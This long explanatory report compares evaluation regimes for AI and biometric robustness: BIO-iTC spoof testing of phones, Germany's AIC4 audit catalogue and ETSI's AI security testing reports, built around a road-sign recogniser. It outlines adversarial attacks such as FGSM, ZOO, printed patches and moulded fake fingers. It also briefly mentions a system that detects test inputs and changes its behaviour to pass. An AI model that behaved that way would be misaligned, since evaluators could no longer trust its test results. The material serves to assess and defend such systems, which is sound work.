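For phones, BIO-iTC fixes some of the entries. Anyone can buy a phone, so access for finding the attack is easy. Access for repeating it is moderate, which adds 4 points, because the phone stops accepting biometrics after a limited number of failures. Finding the attack should score no more than one week. The following illustrative ratings apply these rules:

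| Artefact | Finding | Repeating | Total | Attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from the internet, shown on an ordinary screen | 0 | 4 | 4 | Basic |
| Moulded finger from a print on a glass, with a recipe that a layman can follow | 3 | 4 | 7 | Basic |
| The same moulded finger, if each copy needs a proficient person | 3 | 8 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 3D mask from a cooperative scan, made with specialised equipment within a week each time | 5 | 18 | 23 | Moderate |

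The two ratings of the moulded finger differ only in the skill level assigned to the second attacker. That judgement determines whether the fake counts against a product that must resist Basic attackers.

### The artefact catalogue for unlocking devices

BIO-iTC's requirements form a protection profile module, an add-on to the protection profile for mobile devices. Version 1.1 dates from September 2022. According to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security*, version 2.0 followed in March 2025 and conforms to CC:2022, and a draft of version 2.1 appeared in January 2026. The test counts below come from version 1.1.

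Testing for presentation attacks is optional in every version of the module. A phone can therefore be certified even if no laboratory has tested it with a fake finger, and a buyer has to check the security target to find out whether it was tested. The module also covers only device unlocking, not payments or online banking.

Laboratories have trouble agreeing on artefacts for the same reason they have trouble agreeing on patches. BIO-iTC acknowledges that nobody has a comprehensive model of all possible fakes, so two evaluators could choose different fakes and reach different results for the same phone. To prevent this, it publishes catalogues called toolboxes, one each for eye, face, fingerprint and vein. Each test item includes a recipe for the artefact, the tools and materials needed, the variants to make, and instructions for presenting it. Evaluators may not skip or change any item.

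BIO-iTC's *Biometric PAD Toolbox Overview* (2022) sets out the procedure. The evaluator recruits three people, enrols them on the phone and makes three artefacts from each. Three fingers of one person do not count as three people. The evaluator presents each of the nine artefacts ten times:

| Result for one artefact | Consequence |
|---|---|
| No match or one match in 10 presentations | the product passes this artefact |
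| Two matches in 10 | ten more presentations |
| Still two matches after 20 | the product passes this artefact |
| A third match at any point | the product fails |

These numbers are based on a maximum IAPAR of 15%. BIO-iTC explains the last row by saying that a third match takes the rate above 15%, but three matches in 20 presentations are exactly 15%, which the limit allows. The counting rule is therefore slightly stricter than the requirement.

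The requirement that all nine artefacts fail to get in makes the test stricter still. If every presentation has the same independent chance of success, the binomial formula gives these results:

| True acceptance rate | Chance that one artefact passes the product | Chance that all nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 5% | 96% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 14% |
| 15% | 60% | 1% |

A phone with a true spoof acceptance rate of 10% meets the stated requirement but would fail the evaluation most of the time. Real artefacts vary in quality, so the actual chance of failure will differ, and the evaluator may fail a product only if the attack works reliably and repeatably. Even so, a developer who wants to pass needs a rate well below the published ceiling. An outsider who reads "15%" in the security target would probably underestimate how well the product resists spoofing.

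A fake fingerprint cast in glue hardens, and its success rate may drop within a few weeks. BIO-iTC lets laboratories reuse stored fakes, but only alongside fresh ones, so that a phone doesn't pass because the old fakes have dried out.

After these fixed tests, the evaluator has one week per sensor for penetration testing. The evaluator starts with the artefacts that came closest to success and may depart from the recipes by changing the materials, copying a different person, or practising holding the artefact at another distance. For vein readers, BIO-iTC suggests choosing someone with thicker blood vessels. The improved artefact must take about as much time and money to make as the original, because otherwise it might be beyond what a Basic attacker could do.

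The evaluator also searches for artefacts that researchers have published since the toolbox came out. The evaluator may use a new artefact species only after BIO-iTC has added it to a new version of the toolbox, which typically takes two weeks or less. This keeps testing consistent across laboratories, but it delays the use of new and effective artefacts. According to the BIO-iTC overview, laboratories are also expected to use the version that was current when the evaluation started, unless the national scheme decides otherwise, so a phone could pass even if its evaluator knows of a newer attack.

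### How the score and the rate decide the verdict

A product fails the penetration test if an artefact beats the IAPAR ceiling, does so repeatably, and needs no more than Basic attack potential. Take three results from a test with a 15% ceiling:

| Artefact | Score | Accepted | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph on a screen | 4 | 20% | fail |
| Photograph on paper | 4 | 10% | none |
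| 3D mask | 23 | 80% | none |

The mask fools the sensor most often, but the evaluation doesn't count it against the product because the attack requires a stronger attacker than the product claims to resist. The paper photograph is easy to make but fails too often to be a reliable attack.

An attacker who spends another week usually gets a better fake, so the success rate depends on effort. The penetration test therefore limits time and cost to estimate the highest success rate a Basic attacker can reach. One week of work by one laboratory gives only a lower estimate of that rate, but a second laboratory can try to improve on it under the same limits.

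The 15% ceiling for fakes is much higher than the limit for accidental matches, which the 2026 draft sets at 0.01% for a stranger who presents his own face or finger. If a phone allows five tries before it asks for the passcode, a fake that works 15% of the time on each try gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

That calculation holds only if the 15% applies to single attempts. BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) lets the developer choose between attempts and transactions, where a transaction is a sequence of attempts. If a transaction consists of five attempts, a rate of 15% per transaction corresponds to about 3% per attempt. Two phones with "15%" in their security targets can therefore have per-attempt rates that differ by a factor of about five.

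The same draft would lower the ceiling to 7% for products that claim a higher level of spoof resistance. BIO-iTC's *BIO v2.1 PD1 Proposed Draft Overview* announces testing at AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3 and new values for the scoring table, based on current ISO proposals. Under the draft, products tested at AVA_VAN.2 should withstand attacks rated Enhanced-Basic, although the general method requires only resistance to Basic attackers at that level. The moulded finger, at 11 points, would then count against the product, but the mask, at 23, still would not.

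The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for passwordless login, runs its own certification with the same two ceilings, which its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) dates to 2021. Such catalogues become outdated, and the document's revision history shows that the alliance added tests with deepfake videos in 2023. The earlier *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sorts artefacts for fingerprint, face, eye and voice by attack potential.

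### From fake fingers to patched signs

The procedure could carry over to road-sign recognisers with few changes, though the numbers and some of the assumptions would have to be different. A technical community could publish recipes for adversarial patches that specify the size, the paper, the position on the sign and the program that optimises the pattern. Each approach to a sign would correspond to a transaction, and each camera frame to an attempt. The security target would name the version of the recipes, and anyone with a car and a printer could repeat the test.

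A catalogue suits biometrics because a fake has to resemble a particular person, and there are a limited number of cheap ways to copy a face or a finger. An adversarial patch does not have to resemble anything, so an optimiser can produce a new pattern for every model and every starting point. A developer could therefore train the network to resist the published patches and still leave it vulnerable to others generated by the same program. Test recipes for cars would have to specify how to generate patches, and evaluators would have to generate new ones for each product.

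Patches also take less effort for the attacker and more time for the laboratory than spoofs do. A spoofer needs a photograph or print of each victim and the victim's phone, whereas one patch may work on every car with the same recogniser. Ten presentations to a phone take a few minutes. At three minutes per drive, the 90 patch presentations for a single test item would take four and a half hours, and up to nine hours if every artefact needed a second round.

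Someone who has stolen a phone also controls the light, angle and distance, and can practise on an identical phone beforehand, so a desk test reproduces the attack well. Someone who sticks a patch on a road sign can't control the conditions in which it is seen, so the laboratory has to choose the speeds, distances and weather for the test.

The phone limits the number of tries, so each attack on it gets 4 points for access, but a sign has no such limit. If a proficient attacker spends a month on a patch with public information and ordinary equipment, and a layman then sticks it on the sign, the attack scores 6 on the biometric table (4 for time and 2 for expertise). The same work against a device with a lockout would score 10 and fall outside the Basic band.

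The ceiling is the part that transfers least well to machine-learning robustness testing. An accepted fake unlocks only one phone, and BIO-iTC excludes payments from the use it considers. A phone that wrongly rejects its owner falls back to a passcode, so developers can make the sensor stricter with little inconvenience to users. A car that wrongly rejects a stop sign has no such fallback and must still decide whether to brake.

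Cars would need a much lower limit on the attack success rate, and the biometric test has too few presentations to verify that such a limit is met. Even if all 90 presentations fail and all nine artefacts are equally good, the test shows only that the true success rate is at most about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The two fields also differ in what the laboratory knows. BIO-iTC has evaluators test phones as black boxes and tells them not to demand a detailed design of the spoof detector, partly because attackers could exploit a published description. For AVA_VAN.2, BIO-iTC waives the design documents this level normally requires and assumes attackers have little or no inside knowledge. This is reasonable for fakes that imitate a real face, since a good copy works without knowledge of the software.

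Hill climbing is a biometric equivalent of the white-box attack. The attacker taps the phone's electronics to read how closely each trial matches the owner and improves the fake step by step. The attack potential table can rate this as the work of multiple experts, which alone adds 8 points, so the attack easily scores above the Basic band.

Patches depend much more on the model, and those that Wang and colleagues designed on public detectors mostly failed on commercial cars. A black-box test in the biometric style would show whether a car resists patches computed on another network. To test the car against the white-box attacker that the drafters of ISO/IEC 25959 have in mind for autonomous driving, the laboratory would need the weights of the car's model from the developer.

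## Germany's AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services

The developer of a perception model already has the weights, so it can run white-box tests without giving the weights to a laboratory. Germany's catalogue for AI cloud services, AIC4, relies on in-house testing. The service provider analyses the threats to its model and tests it, and an independent auditor checks how the provider did this. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, a laboratory attacks the product.

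Germany's cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* on 2 February 2021. The catalogue sets a baseline for AI services that improve by learning from training data. It was an early result of the centre for artificial intelligence that BSI set up in 2019.

### An extension of the C5 cloud catalogue

AIC4 builds on C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, which sets minimum security requirements for all types of cloud services. BSI introduced C5 in 2016, and large providers have adopted it. Amazon Web Services' 2025 C5 report covers 183 services.

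C5 covers traditional IT security and IT management, and AIC4 adds only the requirements that machine learning makes necessary. In its answers to common questions, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI therefore advises customers to get both reports. A provider could test robustness carefully and still have poor basic security, such as administrators sharing one password, which an AIC4 report alone might not reveal.

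Sources differ on how strictly AIC4 depends on C5. The audit firm KPMG says that an AIC4 audit is possible only with a valid C5 attestation. BSI also calls C5 a prerequisite, but adds that providers could in principle combine AIC4 with another comparable cloud catalogue.

The criteria cover seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. They apply from development through testing to operation. BSI wrote them for techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, and gives image classification as a typical use. Federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, would need adapted criteria.

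AIC4 leaves out some questions that a customer might expect an AI audit to answer. BSI has no mandate to judge ethical matters, so the catalogue covers bias only where it affects information security. An AIC4 audit also does not assess whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

The catalogue is voluntary for providers. BSI suggests that they consider it if machine learning is a large part of the service or could affect its security, or if customers need to know how the service uses machine learning to judge the risk.

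### Threats, tests, countermeasures and remaining risk

BSI marks the security and robustness criteria with the letters SR. SR-02, for example, builds on OIS-06, a C5 criterion that requires the provider to manage risks systematically. SR-02 adds that this process must include attacks specific to AI.

The provider's duties can be summarised as four tasks. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of evidence an auditor might request for a service that recognises road signs.

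| Task | What the provider has to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | include AI-specific attacks in its risk management (SR-02) | entries in the risk register for adversarial patches, proxy models and altered training photographs |
| Robustness testing | develop tests and run them regularly | the test plan, the attack code, logs that show the date and the model version |
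| Countermeasures | put appropriate safeguards in place | the change record for a patch filter and the results of the next test |
| Remaining risk | tell customers what kind of robustness the service has, how far it goes and where it ends | the list of risks that managers accepted, compared with the description given to customers |

BSI requires the threat assessment to cover attacks that extract data from a model, for instance to recover information about the training photographs, as well as misread images. Such attacks may matter little for a road-sign service, but against a face recogniser they could reveal who was in the training set.

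According to Cognigy's *Explainable AI*, providers develop the tests themselves and repeat them regularly. Cognigy is an interested party, since it sells customer service automation software and has been through an AIC4 audit, but its account fits BSI's own description. The provider therefore decides which attacks to run, how large the perturbation budget is and what result is good enough.

Deciding which safeguards are "appropriate" also takes judgement. A provider that finds its recogniser vulnerable to patches could retrain the model, add a filter, limit the number of queries per account, or decide that its customers face no such attacker. The last choice can be legitimate, since a company that sorts its own archive of sign photographs, for example, has little reason to fear patches. The auditor has to decide whether the provider's reasoning holds for the service it sells.

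The explainability criteria, EX-01 and EX-02, similarly require the provider to analyse how much explanation its service needs and then take suitable measures. BSI acknowledges that the provider's decisions shape the content of these criteria, so it wants the audit report to document the analysis, the measures and their limits.

### What the auditor checks

An audit against criteria consists mostly of examining evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a general procedure, not specific to AIC4. The auditor first learns how the system works and what it is for. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion on whether they satisfy it. The auditor next verifies the evidence, for example by reading official communication logs or watching someone repeat a calculation during an interview, before reaching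 a final opinion.

Repeating a calculation is the most useful of these checks for robustness. If the provider's records give a robust accuracy of 43% against a patch that covers 5% of the sign, the auditor can ask an engineer to rerun the attack on the same 1,000 photographs and model version. A result near 43% confirms the recorded figure. It doesn't rule out a more effective patch, and the auditor, unlike a Common Criteria evaluator, has no duty to design one.

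Two road-sign services can show how much depends on the provider's own target. Both providers test against patches that cover 5% of the sign:

| Service | Target set by the provider | Measured robust accuracy | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 43% | the provider met its target |
| B | 70% | 66% | the provider missed its target and must deal with the gap |

Service B reads 230 more of the 1,000 attacked photographs correctly than A does, but A met its own target and B missed its own. If B's provider had chosen a target of 60%, it would have had no shortfall to explain. An auditor could object that A's target is too low for the service's purpose, but would need grounds for the objection, and AIC4 sets no common figure to cite. A customer who sees both sets of results could still choose B on the strength of them if the two companies used the same photographs and equally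 strong attacks, but they probably didn't.

An audit can reduce this problem by fixing the claim before anyone looks at the tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors begin with a defined robustness claim rather than with whatever test is available. The findings should be traceable to the evidence and the provider's test conditions, and the auditor should state any limits on evidence or access. For service A, the claim might be that the recogniser reads at least 40% of signs correctly under a patch attack. The claim should be written out because it would put off many buyers.

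### Attestation for a day or for a period

A C5 audit results in an attestation, a signed opinion from an independent auditor. The first edition of BSI's cloud catalogue, *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, names ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the audit standard. Accountancy firms use this international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. BSI says that AIC4 audits can follow the same pattern as C5 audits.

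A C5 audit is either Type 1, which assesses whether the provider's measures are suitably designed and in place on a particular date, or Type 2, which also assesses whether they worked over a period. The Warsaw cloud provider CloudFerro has commissioned both from HKKG, a German audit firm. HKKG's *Audit Opinion* (2026) covers a Type 1 audit of CloudFerro's platform service as of 27 February 2026. HKKG's *Audit opinion* (2025) covers a Type 2 audit of CloudFerro's infrastructure service for the period from 8 June 2023 to 7 June 2024.

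The difference matters for a model that changes often. Suppose the provider of a road-sign service commits to running its patch test every quarter. A Type 1 auditor can confirm that the test plan exists and makes sense, while a Type 2 auditor can also check the year's test logs to see whether the provider skipped any.

Even a clean Type 2 report could hide a gap in this case. If the provider retrains the model every month, it releases twelve versions a year and tests at most four of them. The other eight reach customers without a patch test, even though the provider did what it had promised. The flaw is in the test plan, which should tie testing to each release. A customer would have to compare the testing and release schedules to notice the gap.

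The period a report covers also limits its use. A customer who signed a contract in January 2026 relying on a report for the year to June 2024 would have no evidence about the 18 months before signing. BSI recommends asking for the C5 and AIC4 reports at the start and then regularly, for example every year.

No public authority vouches for individual AIC4 reports. BSI doesn't select or recommend auditors, and it neither receives nor reviews the reports. It warns that a report's value depends on the auditor's qualifications and independence and on how complete the report is, and that the existence of a report doesn't imply that the service is robust enough for a given use. Customers bear any remaining risk, and BSI tells them to analyse reports in depth themselves.

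Buyers of an EUCC-certified product can at least rely on a certification body's review and a published security target, but anyone who wants an AIC4 report generally has to ask the provider for it. CloudFerro has put HKKG's opinions online, but a short opinion names the service and the period and may not describe how the company tested anything.

Marketing blurs the difference between an auditor's report and a certificate. KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification", and Cognigy's *Trustworthy AI* claims a "Trustworthy AI status" after an audit by PwC. According to BSI, no procedure exists for certifying conformity with AIC4. Cognigy has an auditor's report, which buyers should ask to read.

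### Why BSI set no common level of robustness

BSI started from the premise that established IT security standards did not cover the new threats to AI, as the news site datensicherheit.de reported in *Artikel mit Schlagwort ‘AIC4’* (2021). Two days after the catalogue's publication, this was also the argument for having one. For ordinary cloud security, an accepted level was achievable. The foreword to BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020) describes a demonstrable and generally accepted level of security as a condition for successful digitalisation.

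Robustness had no such accepted level. BSI describes it as a field of intensive research in which many fundamental questions remain open, and says the extent to which it can be audited is also an open question. It therefore asks providers to analyse what a lack of robustness would cause, make improvements where they can, and be open about the limits.

The other reason is that a cloud provider and its customer each have to assess their own risks, but the customer normally can't see what safeguards the provider has. BSI wants the audit report to supply that information. The customer then decides whether the service is good enough, because only the customer knows what it is for. BSI contrasts AIC4 with ALTAI, a list of questions about trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group, which nobody can formally check in an audit.

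Both reasons are sound for a catalogue that covers chatbots, speech recognition and image classifiers, because a limit such as "at least 60% under a patch attack" would be meaningless for most of them. They are weaker for a single type of product. Biometric laboratories already work to a common limit on accepted fakes, and a similar limit for patched road signs would give the auditor a figure to judge service A against.

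The design also relies on the customer's ability to read a long audit report and work out what is missing from it. A hospital or an insurer can employ someone to do this, but a small firm may file the report and treat it as a certificate.

### Taking the road-sign recogniser through SR-02

Suppose that a supplier offers its recogniser as a cloud service. Map companies and car makers upload photographs taken by vehicles, and the service returns the label of each sign. Under C5, the supplier already keeps a risk register and has a process for deciding which risks to treat. For SR-02 it has to extend the register, and the new entries might look like this:

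| Attack | Supplier's assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on a real sign | likely enough, since anyone can reach a sign; one misreading can end up in a map that many cars use | test every release; compare photographs taken by different cars on different days |
| Thousands of queries to build a patch or train a proxy model | possible for any customer | limit queries per account and investigate unusual patterns |
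| Altered photographs in the training set | serious, because customers' uploads feed the next training run | restrict access to the training data; check samples by hand |
| Pixel changes to an uploaded photograph | only a customer could do this, and would deceive mainly itself | accept the risk and tell customers |

An auditor can check all of this by confirming that the entries exist and reading in the minutes who accepted the last risk and when. A separate criterion, DM-02, also covers the restriction on access to training data. If the supplier never considered patches, the auditor should notice, because they are a well-known attack on this type of model.

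The auditor would find it harder to judge whether "likely enough" is the right rating, or whether comparing photographs from different days helps against a patch that stays up for months. The comparison wouldn't help much, since every car would photograph the same patch. Under SR-02 the supplier makes these judgements, as a car maker does under ISO/SAE 21434.

### The model inside the car

AIC4 covers cloud services, so it doesn't apply to most road-sign recognisers, which run in the vehicle. Moving the same network from the cloud into a car changes nearly everything an audit of the cloud service relied on.

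The supplier can no longer limit queries or keep the weights on its own servers. Robust accuracy measured on uploaded photographs also doesn't account for the camera, the speed, the lighting or the car's memory of earlier signs.

AIC4 also expects the customer to weigh the report against the intended use and to carry the remaining risk. A car maker that buys a recogniser could do this, but drivers and pedestrians could not, because they receive no report and have no risk analysis in which to use it.

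AIC4 would still be relevant to parts of the system. If the car maker trains its network on a cloud service, an AIC4 audit of that service could cover access to the training photographs and the robustness of its training methods. The maker could use the audit report as one piece of evidence in its cybersecurity management, but the report would not show that the car reads patched signs correctly.

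### Use and successors

There is no official count of AIC4 audits because auditors don't report them to BSI. One documented audit, Cognigy's, covers a system that handles conversations with customers rather than images.

The catalogue has had some influence on other frameworks. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published its own assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to complement it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has compared AIC4 with version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix. It found no gap for 210 of the 247 controls (85%), a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for 3. Only 145 controls had no gap when compared with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. AIC4 and the matrix therefore cover much the same subjects. A provider with a weak model could satisfy both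 if it managed the model properly.

BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria and methods is still developing quickly. It hopes the catalogue will contribute to that work and to European certification. BSI's general page on AI still describes the criteria as regularly revised, but the decision not to update them is the more specific statement and so the better guide.

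C5 has a new edition, which Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* dates to 7 April 2026 and describes as non-binding. It includes requirements from the planned EU certification scheme for cloud services. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes that the law nevertheless makes C5 a precondition for many service providers. AIC4 dates from the time of C5:2020, so an auditor who combines it with the new edition has to check that references such as the one to OIS-06 still point to the intended criteria.

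BSI's newer AI catalogues are narrower. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, published by the security firm usd in August 2025, describes one for generative AI in public administration and one for AI in finance. The finance catalogue came from the AICRIV-Finanz project. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a summary by the consultancy d-fine, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness. Each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable testing methods, possible tools and references to regulation such as the EU AI Act. The project team developed and validated the criteria on real uses in the financial sector.

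This is a step towards comparable results. If two banks use the same method from the catalogue to attack their fraud detectors, a supervisor can at least compare the figures. Banks still have considerable freedom. According to the consultancy iason, a questionnaire tailors the evaluation to each system, and a bank may assess itself instead of hiring an external auditor. An outsider can rely less on a self-assessment than on an AIC4 report, even if the self-assessment's tests are better specified.

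Since mid-2019, BSI has worked with the association of German technical inspection agencies (VdTÜV) on requirements for AI in transport. This effort includes AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project on auditing AI in vehicles, and a study that measured the robustness of traffic-sign recognition. BSI also runs a yearly workshop on the auditability of AI with VdTÜV and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. The workshop led to white papers in 2021 and 2022, both titled *Towards Auditable AI Systems*.

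BSI stresses random changes to the input when describing this work. A sign recogniser should cope with bad weather, a damaged camera and dirty signs. Inspectors can test these conditions with a fixed set of photographs or a spray bottle, and different inspectors should get similar results. But a car that reads every muddy stop sign could still misread a clean one with an adversarial patch on it, so a vehicle audit would have to test for both random changes and deliberate attacks.

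## ETSI's reports on AI security and the European standards that followed

Under AIC4, providers develop their own robustness tests. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes techniques they could use. The report comes from the Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) committee of ETSI, a European standards organisation best known for mobile phone standards. The committee has since moved on to requirements that a company can claim to meet.

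### From reports to a European Standard

ETSI's work on AI security began with a December 2020 problem statement on how attackers can harm machine-learning systems. ETSI reissued it under a new number in January 2025, so it now looks newer than the testing report (ETSI, 2025). Cadzow (2025), a set of slides by the committee's chair, also lists reports on countermeasures, data supply chains, the traceability of models and the manipulation of people's images and voices.

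All of these are technical reports, which inform readers but do not bind them. ETSI uses the verb "shall" to state requirements, but does not include it among the verbs it defines for the testing report, so that report contains no requirements to comply with.

In April 2025 ETSI published security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223. In December 2025 it published a European Standard based on that specification, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Because EN 304 223 is a European Standard, national standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards by 30 September 2026.

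### Ways to generate test cases

The testing report covers only machine-learning components. ETSI notes that testers also have to check how a component works with the rest of the system, but the report does not cover that step. For the road-sign recogniser, the methods below therefore apply to the network alone, without the camera or the sign memory that made such a difference in Wang and colleagues' research.

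Testers usually know the right answer in advance for ordinary software, but often don't for a neural network. ETSI calls this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides whether a test has passed. ETSI describes three techniques from ordinary software testing that need few or no labelled photographs.

In coverage-guided fuzzing, a program makes many small random changes to an existing input and keeps the versions that trigger new behaviour. To test a network that processes images, it adds noise to a photograph, up to a limit the tester sets, and checks the values inside the network. It keeps the altered photograph if these values are far enough from those in every earlier test. This can uncover numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns "not a number", without labels.

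Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers to two inputs satisfy a known relation. In ETSI's example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but knows that sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), so a program that returns clearly different values for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π is wrong. For road signs, the tester could darken a photograph slightly and expect the same label, or mirror a "keep left" arrow and expect "keep right". Relations that always hold are hard to find. If the tester darkens a photograph until a person can't read the sign, there is no right answer to compare with. ETSI groups metamorphic testing with fuzzing under mutation testing, since both produce new tests by altering old ones.

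In differential testing, the tester shows the same photographs to the system under test and to a reference system that does the same job, then examines the ones on which they disagree. Researchers have adapted the method to neural networks by calculating which pixel changes would make two networks disagree. ETSI warns that the reference system has errors of its own, which may cause a disagreement. The tester will also miss a patch that fools both networks in the same way.

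### Attacks sorted by the tester's knowledge

ETSI devotes most space to adversarial attacks. It lists 20 techniques, sorted into white-box attacks, where the tester has full knowledge of the model, and black-box attacks, where the tester has none. It rates each technique on computing efficiency, how few queries it needs and the quality of the altered images, which mainly means how little they differ from the originals. The table shows six of the techniques.

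| Attack | Knowledge | Method | Computing efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) | full | one step that uses the whole perturbation budget | high | high | low |
| Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) | full | many small steps, kept within the budget | low | high | medium |
| Carlini/Wagner | full | search for the smallest change that produces the wrong label | low | low | very high |
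| Surrogate model | none | train a proxy model and attack that | low | low | depends on the attack used |
| ZOO | none | estimate the effect of each pixel from queries | low | medium | high |
| Square Attack | none | random changes to square regions | medium | low | medium |

FGSM shows the principle in one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the photograph, y its true label and ε the perturbation budget. L is the loss, a number that grows as the recogniser moves away from the right answer. The sign of its gradient ∇L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, nearly every pixel moves by exactly 8 in the direction that raises the loss. PGD repeats the calculation with smaller steps, which usually finds better examples but takes more computation.

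The Carlini/Wagner attack sets no upper limit on how much it changes the input, so it always succeeds, as ETSI points out. Its success rate is meaningful only if the tester also reports how large the changes were.

ZOO works without access to the model's parameters. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the recogniser's scores to estimate the effect of that value, which takes two queries. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a complete estimate takes 6,144 queries. Holding one printout a minute in front of a car, an attacker would need more than four days to make them all. ZOO reduces the number of queries by working on selected values and on a reduced version of the problem.

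ETSI's ratings of attacks would be useful for estimating an attacker's effort, but they need checking. ETSI rates Square Attack's query efficiency as low in its overview but high in its description of the attack. An evaluator converting query counts into points for elapsed time would have to consult the original research.

None of the 20 techniques uses a printed patch. Square Attack comes closest because it changes square regions of the image, and ETSI expects defending against it to also help against other attacks that replace regions with repeated patterns. A tester of road-sign recognisers would still have to add tests for the effects of printing, viewing angle and lighting.

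ETSI also argues that testers can build a database of adversarial examples, since examples made for one model often work on others. A database saves effort and makes tests repeatable, but a developer can train the network on its contents, as with published patch recipes. ETSI warns against a related trick, in which a system recognises the test inputs and switches out of its normal mode of operation to pass the test.

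### Coverage in a network with two neurons

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have run. This is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every picture. Researchers therefore look at the network's neurons, the units that each compute one number (the activation) from their inputs.

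The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. ETSI's printed formula counts a neuron only if every test picture activates it, so adding a picture can lower the coverage but never raise it. That can't be the intention, since coverage is supposed to show the progress of testing.

A measure called k-multisection neuron coverage avoids the problem. The tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training photographs and divides this range into k equal sections. A section counts as soon as one test picture reaches it:

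coverage = sections reached ÷ (k × number of neurons)

A toy recogniser reduces each photograph to two numbers, redness r and whiteness w, both between 0 and 4. It has two neurons, A = 2r + w and B = r + 2w, and outputs "stop" if A is greater than B and "speed limit" otherwise. In training, both neurons ranged from 0 to 12. Setting k = 3 divides each neuron's range into the sections 0–4, 4–8 and 8–12, giving six sections in total.

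| Photograph | r | w | A | B | Reported label | Sections reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop sign | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | stop | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 2. Speed limit sign | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | speed limit | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 3. Stop sign in glare | 3.6 | 3.4 | 10.6 | 10.4 | stop | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 4. Photograph 3, altered by an attacker | 3.4 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 10.6 | speed limit (wrong) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

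The recogniser reads the first three photographs correctly, and together they reach full coverage. The attacker then makes photograph 4 by changing redness and whiteness in photograph 3 by 0.2 each, a twentieth of the scale, and the recogniser misreads the sign. Photograph 4 falls into the same sections as photograph 3, so it doesn't increase coverage, and a tester who stopped at 100% would never have tried it.

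The printed formula for neuron coverage is wrong because it lets coverage fall when a photograph is added. With the same photographs and a threshold of 5, coverage is 50% after photograph 1, because only neuron A exceeds 5. It drops to 0% after photograph 2, because neither neuron exceeds 5 on both.

Other measures in the report count the neurons that tests push beyond the range seen in training, or the most active neurons in each layer. Surprise adequacy compares a new picture with the training data. In its distance-based version, the tester takes the distance from the new picture's activations to those of the nearest training picture with the same label, then divides it by the distance from that training picture to the nearest one with a different label. If photographs 1 and 2 were the training data, photographs 3 and 4 would both score about 2.1, which would correctly mark them as unusual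 but would not show which one the recogniser misread.

ETSI concludes that coverage metrics are not sufficient to make networks more robust and advises against using them alone. It cites a 2019 study, "There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks", in which Dong and colleagues examined 100 networks with 25 metrics and found that raising coverage did not make networks more robust. Coverage can still help a tester notice, for example, that a set of photographs contains no glare, but it is poor evidence that a recogniser resists attack.

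To decide when to stop, ETSI therefore suggests measuring robustness directly. One option is local adversarial robustness, the largest distance from a given picture within which the label stays the same. In the toy recogniser, an attacker who may change r and w by equal amounts has to close the gap between them, which takes a change of 1.5 each for photographs 1 and 2 but only 0.1 for photograph 3. If the developer had required beforehand that labels survive any change of up to 0.15, photograph 3 would have exposed the weakness. Calculations that cover every possible input can be infeasible for large networks.

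### No pass marks and no rated attackers

In ETSI's terms, a test case fails if it reveals a vulnerability. This gives a clear verdict on one picture, but ETSI has no rule for combining many such verdicts into one for the product. For the recogniser with a robust accuracy of 61%, a tester who ran the same attack would record 390 failed test cases out of 1,000. ETSI wants someone to specify a robustness goal before testing starts, but does not say what the goal should be.

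The report also doesn't rate attackers. It has two levels of attacker knowledge, full and none, while the Common Criteria table has four. Its efficiency ratings describe techniques and don't cover the attacker's skill, equipment or access. FGSM looks easy by these ratings, but it requires the model's weights, and copying them out of a car may be the hardest part of the attack. A Common Criteria laboratory could use the report as a list of attacks to try, but it would have to score them itself.

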